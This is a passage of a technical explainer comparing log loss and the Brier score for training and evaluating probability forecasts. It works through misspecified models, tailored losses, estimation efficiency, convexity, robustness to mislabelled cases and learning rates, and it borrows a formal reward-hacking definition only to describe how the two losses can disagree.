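The two scores can disagree far more sharply than they did about Models 1 and 2. In the same population, half of all cases have a true probability of 0.01 and the other half 0.5. Suppose two forecasters are each exactly right about one half of the cases. Forecaster E assigns 0.0001 to the first half and 0.5 to the second, while Forecaster F assigns 0.01 and 0.6.

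| | Forecast when the truth is 0.01 | Forecast when the truth is 0.5 | Average excess log loss | Average excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster E | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0181 | 0.00005 |
| Forecaster F | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.0102 | 0.005 |

E's excess Brier score is about a hundredth of F's, even though F has the better log loss.

E's forecasts lead to worse decisions than the true probabilities only at thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.01, and F's do so only between 0.5 and 0.6. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so E scores better because F's interval is about ten times as wide. F has the better log loss because the log-loss weight is only about 4 in its interval but ranges from 101 to about 10,000 in E's. An insurer assessing one-in-a-thousand risks would do better with F, and someone betting on near-even events would do better with E.

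It doesn't take an extreme forecast like 0.0001 to produce a reversal. Log loss penalises a small error about 25 times as heavily at 0.01 as at 0.5. If one forecaster is slightly wrong about the rare events and another is slightly wrong about the even ones, the scores will rank them in opposite orders whenever the second error is between one and about five times the first (five being the square root of 25). If the rarer events have a true probability of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the range shrinks to between 1 and 1.67 times, and at 0.3 to between 1 and 1.09 times. (The errors of E and F differ by a factor of ten, which is outside the range for small errors. They still swap places because E's forecast is so close to 0 that the weight is far above its value at 0.01.)

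More data would not remove the disagreement, because these are expected scores. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that different proper scores will rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and that this is unavoidable. Navas gives a similar pair of forecasts for proportions that add up to one, where quadratic loss ranks one forecast higher and Kullback–Leibler loss ranks the other higher.

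### The same conflict in training

Training searches a whole model class rather than comparing two finished forecasters. Even so, a class that doesn't contain the truth may have no model that does well on both scores.

Suppose 90% of cases are low-risk, with a true probability of 0.01, and 10% are high-risk, with a true probability of 0.5. A developer assumes that high-risk cases are ten times as likely to be positive as low-risk ones, so the model predicts θ for the low-risk group and 10θ for the high-risk group, and training chooses only θ. If the true ratio were ten, both scores would lead to the same θ with unlimited data. The true ratio is 50, so no θ fits both groups. The low-risk group needs θ = 0.01, and the high-risk group needs θ = 0.05.

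The excess Brier score is

0.9(θ − 0.01)² + 0.1(10θ − 0.5)².

Setting its derivative to zero gives

1.8(θ − 0.01) + 2(10θ − 0.5) = 0,

which simplifies to 21.8θ = 1.018, so θ = 0.0467.

For log loss, the derivative of each group's expected loss with respect to its prediction q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The high-risk prediction also changes ten times as fast as θ, so the condition is

0.9 × (θ − 0.01)/(θ(1 − θ)) + 0.1 × 10 × (10θ − 0.5)/(10θ(1 − 10θ)) = 0.

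Multiplying by θ(1 − θ)(1 − 10θ) clears the fractions:

0.9(θ − 0.01)(1 − 10θ) + 0.1(10θ − 0.5)(1 − θ) = 0.

Expanding and changing the sign gives

10θ² − 2.04θ + 0.059 = 0.

The solutions are 0.0349 and 0.169. The larger one would make the high-risk prediction 1.69, which is not a probability, so θ = 0.0349.

| | Low-risk prediction | High-risk prediction | Excess log loss | Excess Brier score |
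|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on log loss | 0.0349 | 0.349 | 0.0162 | 0.00284 |
| Trained on the Brier score | 0.0467 | 0.467 | 0.0200 | 0.00132 |

Each fit is the best in its class on the score it was trained on. Training on log loss instead of the Brier score more than doubles the excess Brier score, from 0.00132 to 0.00284. The total Brier score also includes 0.0339 of unavoidable uncertainty, so it rises by only about 4%, from 0.0352 to 0.0367.

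The weight function explains why the fits differ. For any proper score, training settles where the average of

(q − p) × w(q) × (rate at which q changes with θ)

is zero. In this example, that is where the low-risk group's pull towards a smaller θ balances the high-risk group's pull towards a larger one. At θ = 0.0467, leaving out the weights, the low-risk group pulls with a force of 0.9 × 0.0367 = 0.033 and the high-risk group with 0.1 × 10 × 0.033 = 0.033. The Brier weight is the same for both groups, so the forces balance and training stops there.

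Log loss multiplies the low-risk group's pull by 22.5 and the high-risk group's by only 4.0, so θ falls until the two pulls balance again at 0.0349. The low-risk predictions are then closer to the truth, but the high-risk predictions are off by 0.151 instead of 0.033. The Brier score penalises that error heavily because squaring makes one large error count more than several small ones, and the score's constant weight doesn't offset this.

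### Wrong models on which the scores agree

Log loss and the Brier score don't always pick different models when none fits the truth. In *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015) fitted a deliberately wrong logistic model in four simulated settings. The model assumed that the log-odds of the event were θx, a straight line through zero, but the true log-odds followed a curve. They simulated a million cases per setting, so chance would hardly affect the fitted θ, and spread the input x evenly over a fixed range.

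| True log-odds | Range of x | θ from log loss | θ from the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5x + 0.2x³ | −2.5 to 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| −0.5x + 0.2x² | −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| −0.5x + 0.2x³ | −1 to 4 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| √x | 0 to 10 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The model is wrong in all four rows, but the two scores lead to different coefficients only in the last two. Elliott and colleagues trace agreement like that in the first two rows to symmetry. They prove that if the true probabilities, the model and the inputs are all symmetric about zero, and the model's overestimates and underestimates balance in a particular way, then log loss leads to the same coefficient as a lopsided score that emphasises low probabilities. They consider these conditions quite restrictive and expect real data to violate them often.

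For log loss and the Brier score, there is probably also a simpler reason. With a coefficient of 0.22 and inputs no larger than 2.5, the model's predictions stay between 37% and 63%. With a coefficient of −0.44, they stay between 25% and 75%. Over that wider range, the log-loss weight varies only from 4 to about 5.3, so it is nearly constant, like the Brier weight.

In the last row, some predictions are close to 1. At x = 9, where the true probability is 95.3%, the log-loss fit predicts 98.0% and the Brier fit predicts 99.4%. Both are overconfident, but the Brier fit is more so. At x = 1, where the true probability is 73.1%, the Brier fit is closer, predicting 63.9% to the log-loss fit's 60.6%. Log loss penalises overconfidence near 1 too heavily for the improvement at x = 1 to make up for it.

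In the third row, the high weight that log loss gives to predictions near 1 has the opposite effect and makes the coefficient larger. At x = 4 the true probability is almost exactly 1, and both fits predict less than that. The larger coefficient brings the log loss fit closer, at 91.7% compared with 88.5% for the Brier fit. But it makes the prediction worse at x = 1, where the true probability is 42.6% and the log loss fit gives 64.6%, compared with 62.5% for the Brier fit. Whether training on log loss makes a model more or less cautious than training on the Brier score therefore depends on where the model is wrong.

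These differences can change decisions. In the last setting, someone who acts when the predicted probability exceeds 90% would act when x is above 5.1 with the log-loss fit and above 3.9 with the Brier fit. An eighth of all cases lie between these cut-offs. The right cut-off is 4.8, so the log-loss fit is better for this person. For someone who acts above 70%, the right cut-off is 0.7, and the Brier fit's cut-off of 1.5 is closer to it than the log-loss fit's 2.0. The Brier fit has the lower Brier score because it does better on average over all thresholds, though not at every one.

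Patton (2019) states in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* that if a model for forecasting a mean can't represent the true mean, its fitted parameters may depend on which Bregman loss the forecaster uses, even with unlimited data. This covers yes-or-no outcomes, since the mean of an outcome coded 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1.

In Patton's example, the outcome equals x² plus noise, but the forecaster fits a straight line. When x is normally distributed with a mean and variance of 1, squared error gives a line with a slope of 2. A Bregman loss that puts more weight on errors at low forecasts gives a slope of 1, which fits the left side of the curve better, while one that puts less weight there gives a slope of 4, which fits the right side better. If x instead has a mean of 0, all of these losses pick the same flat line, even though the model is still wrong.

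The same paper shows that rankings can change too. In one simulation, Patton compared two crude forecasts of a series in which each value depends on the previous five. Repeating the last value did better under squared error, while averaging the last two did better under losses that treat overprediction and underprediction very differently.

Patton concludes that whoever commissions a forecast should name the exact score in advance, because a request for just a mean or a probability doesn't tell forecasters with imperfect models which errors to avoid. For a developer whose target is the Brier score, this is an argument for training on the Brier score. Patton adds that when data are limited, a method that optimizes a slightly wrong target may do better if its results vary less from sample to sample.

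### Fitting the loss to one threshold

A developer who cares about only one decision threshold can choose a loss whose weight function is concentrated around that threshold. Buja and colleagues call this tailoring.

Their first demonstration recreates a 2003 example by Hand and Vinciotti. Each case has two inputs between 0 and 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a square. The true probability depends only on the point's direction from the bottom-left corner, rising steadily from 0 along the bottom edge to 1 along the left edge. The points with a probability of 0.3 therefore lie on a straight line at 27 degrees to the bottom edge, and those with a probability of 0.5 lie on the diagonal.

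A logistic regression with two inputs also has straight boundaries, but they are all parallel, so it can match any one of the true boundaries but not all of them. Buja and colleagues simulated 4,000 points and fitted the model with ordinary log loss. The fitted boundary for a probability of 0.3 ran almost parallel to the diagonal and cut across the true one. When they replaced log loss with a proper score that put most of its weight near 0.3, the fitted boundary came close to the true one.

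Training on the Brier score would probably not have helped. Swapping the two inputs in the example turns each probability into one minus itself, and both log loss and the Brier score treat positive and negative cases alike. Both should therefore give boundaries parallel to the diagonal, and the fits could differ only in how steeply the probability rises across it. The spiral example shows that a loss's weights can determine which part of the truth a wrong model captures, but not that the Brier score succeeds where log loss fails.

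Hand and Vinciotti got their result by changing the fitting algorithm so that cases with predictions near the threshold counted for more. Buja and colleagues showed that this amounts to minimising a proper score with a bell-shaped weight function centred on the threshold. As the bell widens, the weight approaches a constant and the method approaches training on the Brier score, which is therefore its least specialised version.

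The second demonstration used real data on diabetes among the Pima people of Arizona. After removing records with impossible values, Buja and colleagues had 724 cases. They split these at random 400 times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. They fitted an ordinary logistic regression on 200 of the splits, and the same kind of model with a loss tailored to high probabilities on the other 200.

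They scored both on cost-weighted error, the loss from decisions at a single threshold. Tailoring clearly helped only at a threshold of 0.95, where a false positive is 19 times as bad as a missed case. At 0.90 the gain was of borderline statistical significance, and at 0.50 the tailored model did slightly worse than ordinary logistic regression.

This is modest evidence for matching the training loss to the target. The target was cost-weighted error, not the Brier score, and the tailored loss was much further from log loss than the Brier score is. The 400 splits also reuse the same 724 people, so they are better evidence of how stable the result is in this data set than of what would happen in another. Still, as the weight function would lead one to expect, the tailored loss did better where it has most of its weight and slightly worse elsewhere.

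A proper score is a weighted sum of losses at different thresholds. Tailoring can work because a single model can do no better on that sum than a collection of models, each fitted to its own threshold. A model that contains the truth is best at every threshold, so fitting separate models gains nothing. When the model is wrong, improving it at one threshold may make it less accurate at another.

Buja and colleagues therefore expect tailoring to help most with rigid models, such as linear ones, and less with flexible ones, such as large sums of small decision trees. Boosting's loss emphasises extreme probabilities even more than log loss does, but they think boosting succeeds despite this because its models are flexible enough that the loss matters little. If that is right, the choice between log loss and the Brier score should also matter less as models become more flexible, at least with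 plenty of data.

*Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) precisely defines the best surrogate for binary problems and identifies situations in which two convex losses are incommensurable, so that neither counts as better. There may therefore be no single surrogate that beats the others whatever the target.

### When matching the two scores pays

With unlimited data, no model can get a better Brier score than the model from the same class that was trained on it. A model trained on another score can tie it, though, in which case training on the Brier score has no advantage. Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, studied when training on the target score makes a difference in practice. They call a forecast "coherent" if no forecast trained on a different score beats it on the score it was trained on, measured on new data, and "strictly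 coherent" if it beats all the others on that score.

They worked with simulated financial returns, which can take any value, so each forecast was a whole distribution rather than a single probability. They trained one type of model once on each of six proper scores and tested each version on all six. The scores included the log score, which is the counterpart of log loss for such outcomes, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for the events "the return is at most z" over every value of z. The other four rewarded accuracy in the lower or upper tail of the distribution. Each comparison used 5,000 new observations.

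When Martin and colleagues generated data from a process with the same form as the model, the choice of training score made almost no difference. When they instead generated returns with far more extreme values than the model allowed for, each version of the model did best on the score it was trained on. These advantages shrank as they made extreme returns less common and the model less wrong.

In a third set of simulations, the model was wrong in the same way and also fixed the average return at zero. The table shows the score for the lowest 10% of returns in the simulations with the most extreme values. The score's sign is reversed, so lower is better.

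| Training score | Lower-tail loss, average free to vary | Lower-tail loss, average fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tail (lowest 10%) | 0.520 | 0.565 |
| Upper tail (highest 10%) | 0.957 | 0.564 |
| Log score | 0.568 | 0.568 |

When the model's average could vary, training on the lower tail gave a clear advantage in that tail, while training on the upper tail did very badly there. When the average was fixed, the choice of training score hardly mattered, because the model is a symmetric bell curve. With its centre fixed, it can assign more probability to large losses only by assigning more to large gains as well, so training on either tail leads to nearly the same curve.

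Martin and colleagues conclude that training on the score used for evaluation helps only if the wrong model is flexible enough for that score to reward what it is designed to reward. When the model is flexible enough, the benefit grows as the model gets further from the truth.

Their results for the log score and the CRPS come closest to a comparison of log loss and the Brier score. With the most extreme returns, the model trained on the CRPS had a CRPS of 1.233 and the one trained on the log score had 1.248, only about 1% worse. Fixing the average at zero left both figures unchanged, so the CRPS was the only score for which training on the score used for evaluation still gave the best result. With milder returns, the difference fell to 0.001 and then to zero. These figures come from models of returns, though, and the difference may be quite different for a classifier.

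In the example with high-risk and low-risk cases, the two scores would agree if the model had to give everyone the same prediction, or if it could give each group its own. They disagree when the model is flexible enough to improve accuracy for one group at the other's expense, but not flexible enough to get both right. Whether the training loss matters therefore depends on which trade-offs the model can make, as well as how wrong it is.

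### Log loss as a hackable proxy

This situation fits a definition of reward hacking from reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by maximising a numerical reward. Designers often can't write down the reward they want, so they use a proxy. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy leads to poor results on the true reward.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if, for some pair of policies (ways of acting), one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms. If the robot earns a reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

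To apply the definition to classifiers, replace policies with models and rewards with losses, so that lower is better. Log loss is the proxy and the Brier score is the true objective. The pair is hackable if some change of model lowers the log loss and raises the Brier score. Replacing forecaster E with forecaster F does exactly that. (Only the definition carries over directly. The theorems in the paper concern reward functions over policies.)

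Hackability is possible even though both scores are lowest at the true probabilities. Skalse and colleagues define it by comparing pairs of policies, not by looking at the best one, because a search may stop at any point. A model class that contains E, F and the truth is therefore also hackable, even though training on either score to completion with unlimited data would reach the truth.

The definition is also symmetric. If a change from E to F improves log loss and worsens the Brier score, the reverse change does the opposite, so the Brier score is a hackable proxy for log loss as well.

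For example, suppose the model that fixes the risk ratio at ten starts training at θ = 0.09, and training lowers θ in small steps, each of which improves the log loss.

| θ | Excess log loss | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.106 | 0.0218 |
| 0.0467 | 0.0200 | 0.00132 |
| 0.0349 | 0.0162 | 0.00284 |

The Brier score improves along with the log loss until θ reaches 0.0467. After that, any further improvement in log loss makes the Brier score worse. Skalse and colleagues describe the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where the true reward may rise with the proxy at first and then collapse. Here the Brier score does not collapse, and the final model still has only about an eighth of the excess Brier score it started with.

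Whether two objectives are hackable depends on which models are available. If θ had to stay between 0.0467 and 0.1, lowering it would always improve both scores, so the pair would not be hackable within that range. Training that started at θ = 0.01 and stopped at 0.0349 would also improve both scores throughout. A developer could therefore see both scores improve throughout a training run and still end up with a model whose excess Brier score is more than twice the lowest in the class.

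By this definition nearly every useful proxy is hackable, so the label is of limited use to a developer. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive because, in the setting Skalse and colleagues studied, only a proxy equivalent to the true reward up to scaling would pass. The paper proposes a definition with a threshold, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The proxy must first be correlated with the true reward, relative to some reference policy. It is hackable if the policy that is best on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

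By that threshold, whether training on log loss helps depends on the model being replaced. Compared with the starting model, where θ = 0.09, it greatly improves the Brier score. But if someone has already fitted the model to the Brier score, giving θ = 0.0467, retraining it on log loss makes that score worse.

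## Finite data and optimisation: when training on log loss gives the better Brier score

If the sample matched the population exactly, as it would with unlimited data, and training found the lowest point of the loss, no training loss could give a better Brier score than training on the Brier score itself. Real samples contain chance variation, and training on log loss can reduce its effect enough to produce the better Brier score. Log loss is also easier to minimise with a logistic link. However, a few wrong labels or very unusual cases can badly distort a model trained on log loss.

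### Less noise when the model is right

The model in the earlier example predicts θ for a low-risk 90% of cases and 10θ for a high-risk 10%. This time the true probabilities are 0.05 and 0.5, so the model is correct when θ is 0.05. In a sample of n cases, the observed frequencies differ from these probabilities by chance, so the fitted θ differs from 0.05.

The size of that error follows from a standard argument. For each case, let s be the derivative of the loss with respect to θ. Training settles where the average of s is zero. At the true θ, the expected value of s is zero, but in a sample the average is some small number e. Near that point, the average of s rises with θ at a rate of about K, the expected derivative of s, so the fitted θ misses the true one by about e/K. If J is the variance of s for a single case, then e has variance J/n, and

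variance of the fitted θ ≈ J/(nK²).

*Minimum Scoring Rule Inference* (Dawid, Musio and Ventura, 2014) gives this formula for any proper score and any number of coefficients. With more than one coefficient, J and K are matrices.

For a yes-or-no outcome, s = (q − y)w(q)q′, where w is the weight function and q′ is the rate at which q changes with θ. Here q′ is 1 in the low-risk group and 10 in the high-risk group. When the model is right, (q − y)² has an expected value of p(1 − p), which gives

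J = average of p(1 − p)w(p)²q′², and K = average of w(p)q′².

Under log loss, w(p) is 1/(p(1 − p)), so J and K are equal:

0.9 × 1/0.0475 + 0.1 × 100/0.25 = 18.95 + 40 = 58.95.

The variance is therefore 1/(58.95n), or 0.0170/n. Under the Brier score, w(p) is 2, so

J = 4 × (0.9 × 0.0475 + 0.1 × 100 × 0.25) = 10.17,

K = 2 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100) = 21.8,

and the variance is 10.17/(21.8²n), or 0.0214/n.

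An error of e in θ adds 0.9e² + 0.1(10e)² = 10.9e² to the Brier score, so the expected excess Brier score is about 0.185/n after training on log loss and 0.233/n after training on the Brier score. A developer who trains on the Brier score needs about 26% more data to reach the same expected Brier score as one who trains on log loss.

Training on log loss does better because it combines the two groups' estimates of θ more efficiently. One estimate is the frequency in the low-risk group, with a variance of 0.053/n, and the other is a tenth of the frequency in the high-risk group, with a variance of 0.025/n. The best average weights them by the reciprocals of their variances, 32% and 68%. Training on log loss gives these weights in large samples. Training on the Brier score gives weights of 8% and 92%, which wastes much of the information about θ in the low-risk cases.

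No other proper score can beat log loss here. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

K² ≤ J × average of q′²/(p(1 − p)).

So J/K² is at least 1 divided by that average, and this lower limit is the log-loss variance. This is the simplest case of the classical result that maximum likelihood is efficient, meaning that it has the smallest large-sample variance when the model is right. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, note that other proper scores are typically less efficient but more robust or easier to compute with.

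The precision lost by training on the Brier score instead of log loss depends on how widely p(1 − p) varies between cases. For a model with one coefficient, Kantorovich's inequality gives an upper limit on this loss. If all the true probabilities lie between 0.3 and 0.7, training on the Brier score raises the variance of the estimated coefficient by less than 1%. Between 0.1 and 0.9 the increase can reach 28%, and between 0.01 and 0.99 the variance can be almost seven times as large. These are worst cases, and the increase for the ten-times model is well below its limit.

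The gain is also small relative to the whole score. With 1,000 cases, training on log loss lowers the expected Brier score by about 0.00005, while the score itself is 0.068, nearly all of it unavoidable uncertainty. A slight error in the model can outweigh this gain. Suppose the low-risk probability is really 0.04, so that the true ratio is 12.5 instead of ten. By the same kind of calculation, log loss then gives the better expected Brier score only up to roughly 650 cases. With more data, training on the Brier score does better, because the noise shrinks but the model's error remains.

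Elliott and colleagues similarly argue that efficiency justifies maximum likelihood if the model is right, but that in practice the model is very likely wrong. That seems fair for large data sets. For a hospital with a few hundred patients and a sensible model, efficiency is probably still some reason to use maximum likelihood.

### Correcting a confident mistake

Most training software works by gradient descent. It computes the slope of the loss, called the gradient, and moves the model a small step downhill in proportion to it. A logistic model turns its raw output F into a probability with the formula q = 1/(1 + e^(−F)), and the derivative of q with respect to F is q(1 − q). By the chain rule, the gradient of a proper score with respect to F is

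(q − y) × w(q) × q(1 − q).

For log loss, the weight 1/(q(1 − q)) cancels the factor q(1 − q) and leaves a gradient of q − y. For the Brier score, the gradient is 2(q − y)q(1 − q). The table compares the two gradients for an event that happened.

| Predicted probability q | Log-loss gradient | Brier gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.500 | −0.250 |
| 0.333 | −0.667 | −0.296 |
| 0.1 | −0.900 | −0.162 |
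| 0.001 | −0.999 | −0.002 |

For an event that happened, the log-loss gradient approaches −1 as the prediction gets worse. The Brier gradient is largest at a prediction of one third, then shrinks towards zero. A prediction of 0.001 gets nearly the worst possible Brier score, but a small change in F barely changes q, so the score barely improves.

Suppose we adjust F for this one case in steps equal to the gradient. The prediction passes 0.5 after eight steps under log loss, but takes more than 500 under the Brier score. The difference is smaller in real training, because cases share coefficients and the other cases may pull F in the right direction. Many optimisers also adapt the size of their steps. Still, a model that starts out confidently wrong about many cases may improve very slowly when trained on the Brier score, so a developer who stops training after a fixed time may get a better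 Brier score by training on log loss.

### Convexity and canonical links

A smooth function of one variable is convex if its slope never falls as the variable rises. It cannot have two separate valleys, so a search that keeps going downhill in suitably small steps won't get stuck above the lowest point. The slope of log loss with respect to F is q − y, which always rises with F, so log loss is convex in F. The Brier score is not. When y = 1, its slope falls from −0.002 at q = 0.001 to −0.296 at q = 1/3 before it starts to rise. When y = 0, its slope falls as q rises above 2/3.

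On a single case, this only slows optimisation, because the Brier score has at most one local minimum. Reid and Williamson prove this for the expected loss of any proper score with a smooth, invertible link, but they note that a sum of such losses can have several local minima.

Even with five cases, the result of training on the Brier score can depend on the starting point. Suppose the model's log-odds are θx, four cases have x = 1 and turn out positive, and one has x = 10 and turns out negative. If training on the Brier score starts at θ = 0, it settles near θ = −0.10 with an average Brier score of 0.235. If it starts at θ = 1, θ keeps growing and the score approaches 0.200, because the model gets four cases right and the fifth wrong. Training on log loss reaches θ = −0.13 from any start, with a Brier score of 0.236. Convexity guarantees that training finds the lowest log loss, but the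 model with the lowest log loss may not have the lowest Brier score, as in this example.

Reid and Williamson also work out which proper scores are convex under a given link. With the logistic link, a convex score must put at least 13 times as much weight on a probability of 0.01 as on 0.5, so it must share some of log loss's emphasis on extreme probabilities. Log loss meets this condition, but the Brier score, which weights all probabilities equally, does not.

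Changing the link can also make the loss convex. Buja and colleagues define the canonical link of a proper score as the link F whose derivative dF/dq equals the weight function w(q). Then dq/dF = 1/w(q), so the weight cancels and the gradient is q − y for every proper score. Since q rises with F, the loss is always convex.

The canonical link for log loss is the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), which is why the logistic function suits it well. The canonical link for the Brier score is a straight line, F = 2q, so a raw output below 0 or above 2 gives a "probability" below 0 or above 1. Buja and colleagues observe that people usually pair squared error with a straight-line link and often get such impossible estimates, and they think a link like the logistic would make more sense. A developer who trains on the Brier score must therefore give up convexity or find another way to keep the predictions in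 range.

Training on the Brier score can be practical even without convexity. Chi and Scott (2011), in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, fit logistic models to the Brier score iteratively. At each step they replace the loss with a convex quadratic that equals it at the current coefficients and is nowhere below it. Minimising this quadratic is an ordinary least-squares problem and never raises the Brier score, though the method may still end at a local minimum that is not the global one. In a neural network, F is not a linear function of the coefficients, so log loss is no longer guaranteed to be convex either.

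### One wrong label among a thousand

Suppose 1,000 patients are all healthy, but a clerk has recorded one of them as ill. A sharp model that gives every patient a one-in-a-billion chance of illness is closer to the truth than a cautious model that gives every patient 1%.

| | Log loss, correct labels | Log loss, one wrong label | Log loss, one wrong label, clipped at 0.001 | Brier score, one wrong label |
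|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp model | 0.0000 | 0.0207 | 0.0079 | 0.00100 |
| Cautious model | 0.0101 | 0.0146 | 0.0146 | 0.00108 |

The single wrong label adds 20.7 to the sharp model's total log loss, which is enough to reverse the ranking even though the model does better on each of the other 999 patients. The same label adds at most 1 to either model's total Brier score, and the sharp model stays ahead.

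Clipping restores the right order. If the software raises every prediction below 0.001 to 0.001, the wrong label adds at most 6.9. But clipping also stops training from correcting a prediction beyond the limit, because changing it slightly leaves the clipped loss unchanged and the gradient is therefore zero. If the patient really had been ill, the sharp model would have made a serious mistake, and a developer would want a strong correction. Both losses depend only on the prediction and the recorded label, so they are the same whether the clerk or the model made the error.

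The influence function measures how much a single case shifts the fitted coefficients per unit of contamination. It is proportional to s/K in the notation above. Dawid and colleagues show that the Brier score's constant weight helps keep influence bounded, while the log-loss weight grows without limit near zero, and maximum likelihood typically has unbounded influence.

In a logistic regression, a case with input x and a wrong label has an influence under log loss proportional to (y − q)x, which grows with x. Under the Brier score, the influence has an extra factor of q(1 − q). For an extreme input, this factor shrinks much faster than x grows, so the case has little influence. The negative case with x = 10 in the example above is an outlier of this kind. It makes θ negative in the log-loss fit but has little effect on the better of the two Brier minima.

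Dawid and colleagues tested the practical effect by simulating a bell-shaped outcome, so their evidence for yes-or-no outcomes is indirect. In each of 5,000 repetitions, they used a sample of 30 to build regions that should contain the true mean and spread 95% of the time. With clean data, the regions contained the true values 94% of the time for the likelihood method and 93% for a method based on the quadratic score, the counterpart of the Brier score. When 5% of the data came from a distribution ten times as wide, the likelihood method's rate fell to 36%, while the quadratic score method's was 94%.

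Chi and Scott compared the two losses on a logistic model with simulated data. They started with one input and added 5 and then 10 outliers among the negative cases. The outliers pulled the maximum-likelihood (log loss) coefficient towards zero, which flattened the fitted curve. The curve fitted to the Brier score was virtually the same with 0, 5 or 10 outliers.

They then added 999 irrelevant inputs and a lasso penalty, which shrinks coefficients and sets the weakest to zero. As the number of outliers grew, the one useful input became hard to distinguish from the irrelevant ones under maximum likelihood, but it still stood out under the Brier score. Outliers already shrink the coefficients of a logistic regression, and the penalty shrinks them further, which weakens the usual reply that regularisation limits the damage. The penalty does, however, prevent extreme predictions and the huge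 losses that come with them.

Another remedy is trimming, which leaves out cases that fit badly. *Robust Identification of Target Genes and Outliers in Triple-negative Breast Cancer Data* (2018) describes a version of logistic regression that maximises the likelihood of the remaining cases and penalises the coefficients. Trimming keeps the log-loss formula for those cases, but it can discard rare cases with correct labels.

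However, the Brier score is more sensitive than log loss to some wrong labels. In the ten-times model with 1,000 cases, changing one high-risk label from 0 to 1 raises θ by 0.00092 under the Brier score and by about 0.00068 under log loss. Changing a low-risk label raises it by 0.00009 under the Brier score and 0.00036 under log loss. The Brier fit depends mostly on the high-risk group, so errors there affect it more.

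Widespread random errors defeat both losses. If a share α of all labels flip at random, the probability of a positive label becomes

α(1 − p) + (1 − α)p.

With 5% of labels flipped, a true probability of 0.01 becomes 0.059. Reid and Williamson point out that the expected value of every strictly proper score is lowest when the forecast equals this corrupted probability. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training on either score would therefore lead the model to predict 0.059. Training on the Brier score helps when isolated cases clash with the pattern of the rest, and only if the model is rigid enough to keep to that pattern.

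### How a wrong model slows learning

A wrong model can also need far more data to perform nearly as well as the best model in its class. *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (Marsden, Duchi and Valiant, 2021) compares a fitted model's expected loss with that of the best model in the same class. When the class contains the truth and the model is fitted by maximum likelihood, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size, so ten times as much data leaves a tenth of the gap.

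Let γ be the misspecification, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true distribution and the nearest model give to any event. Let B be the largest log-odds that a logistic regression may reach, with B at least 1. Marsden and colleagues prove that for any method that returns a model from the class, the worst-case gap in log loss is at least a constant times the smaller of

√(γB/n) and e^(2B/5)/n.

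While the first expression is the smaller one, cutting this lower limit tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. With γ = 0.05, the first expression stays smaller until about 6,000 cases if B = 10, and until about nine million if B = 20.

The proof uses pairs of populations that have different best models but are so similar that n cases aren't enough to tell them apart reliably. A model that suits one population then does badly on the other. Such pairs are easiest to construct where the loss is steep but almost straight, because the minimum is hard to locate without curvature. Log loss has this shape for confident wrong predictions. At log-odds of 10, its slope can be almost 1 while its curvature is only 0.00005.

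Training on log loss eventually gets past this slow phase because log loss is convex. For the Brier score with a logistic link, Marsden and colleagues state, without a full proof, that the worst-case gap shrinks no faster than n^(−3/4) whenever the model can be wrong at all. Cutting the gap tenfold then takes about 22 times as much data, however large n becomes.

A rough calculation explains the exponent. Chance gives the average loss a spurious slope of about n^(−1/2). At an ordinary minimum, the curvature is fixed, so this slope moves the estimate by about n^(−1/2) and adds about n^(−1/2) × n^(−1/2) = n^(−1) to the loss. The Brier score has points with no curvature, such as q = 1/3 when y = 1. Near such a point, the curvature may grow only in proportion to the distance moved. The estimate then moves by about n^(−1/4), which adds about n^(−1/4) × n^(−1/2) = n^(−3/4) to the loss.

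The limit applies to every method that returns a model from the class and is judged by the Brier score, including training on log loss, so it is not a reason to replace the Brier score with log loss in training. Training on log loss may also converge to a different model than training on the Brier score would, as it does when the ten-times ratio is wrong.

A learner can avoid the limit by using predictions from outside the class. For example, the average of two logistic regressions' predictions is usually a curve that no single logistic regression can produce. If it isn't yet clear from the data which of the two is better, averaging avoids the risk of relying entirely on the worse one.

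Marsden and colleagues use an algorithm of Vovk's that predicts with a weighted average of all the models in the class and reduces each model's weight exponentially as its losses add up. The algorithm's guarantee is easiest to see with m candidate models and log loss. The weighted average gives the whole sequence of outcomes a probability equal to the plain average of the m candidates' probabilities for it. That is at least 1/m of the best candidate's probability, so the algorithm's total log loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most ln m, whatever the outcomes are.

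For the Brier score, the corresponding limit is 2 ln m. With 100 candidates and 10,000 cases, that is about 0.0009 per case, and it holds even if every candidate is wrong. For a class of models with d coefficients, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to d ln n/n. A developer can therefore target the Brier score directly and still learn quickly, but has to use an average instead of one set of coefficients.

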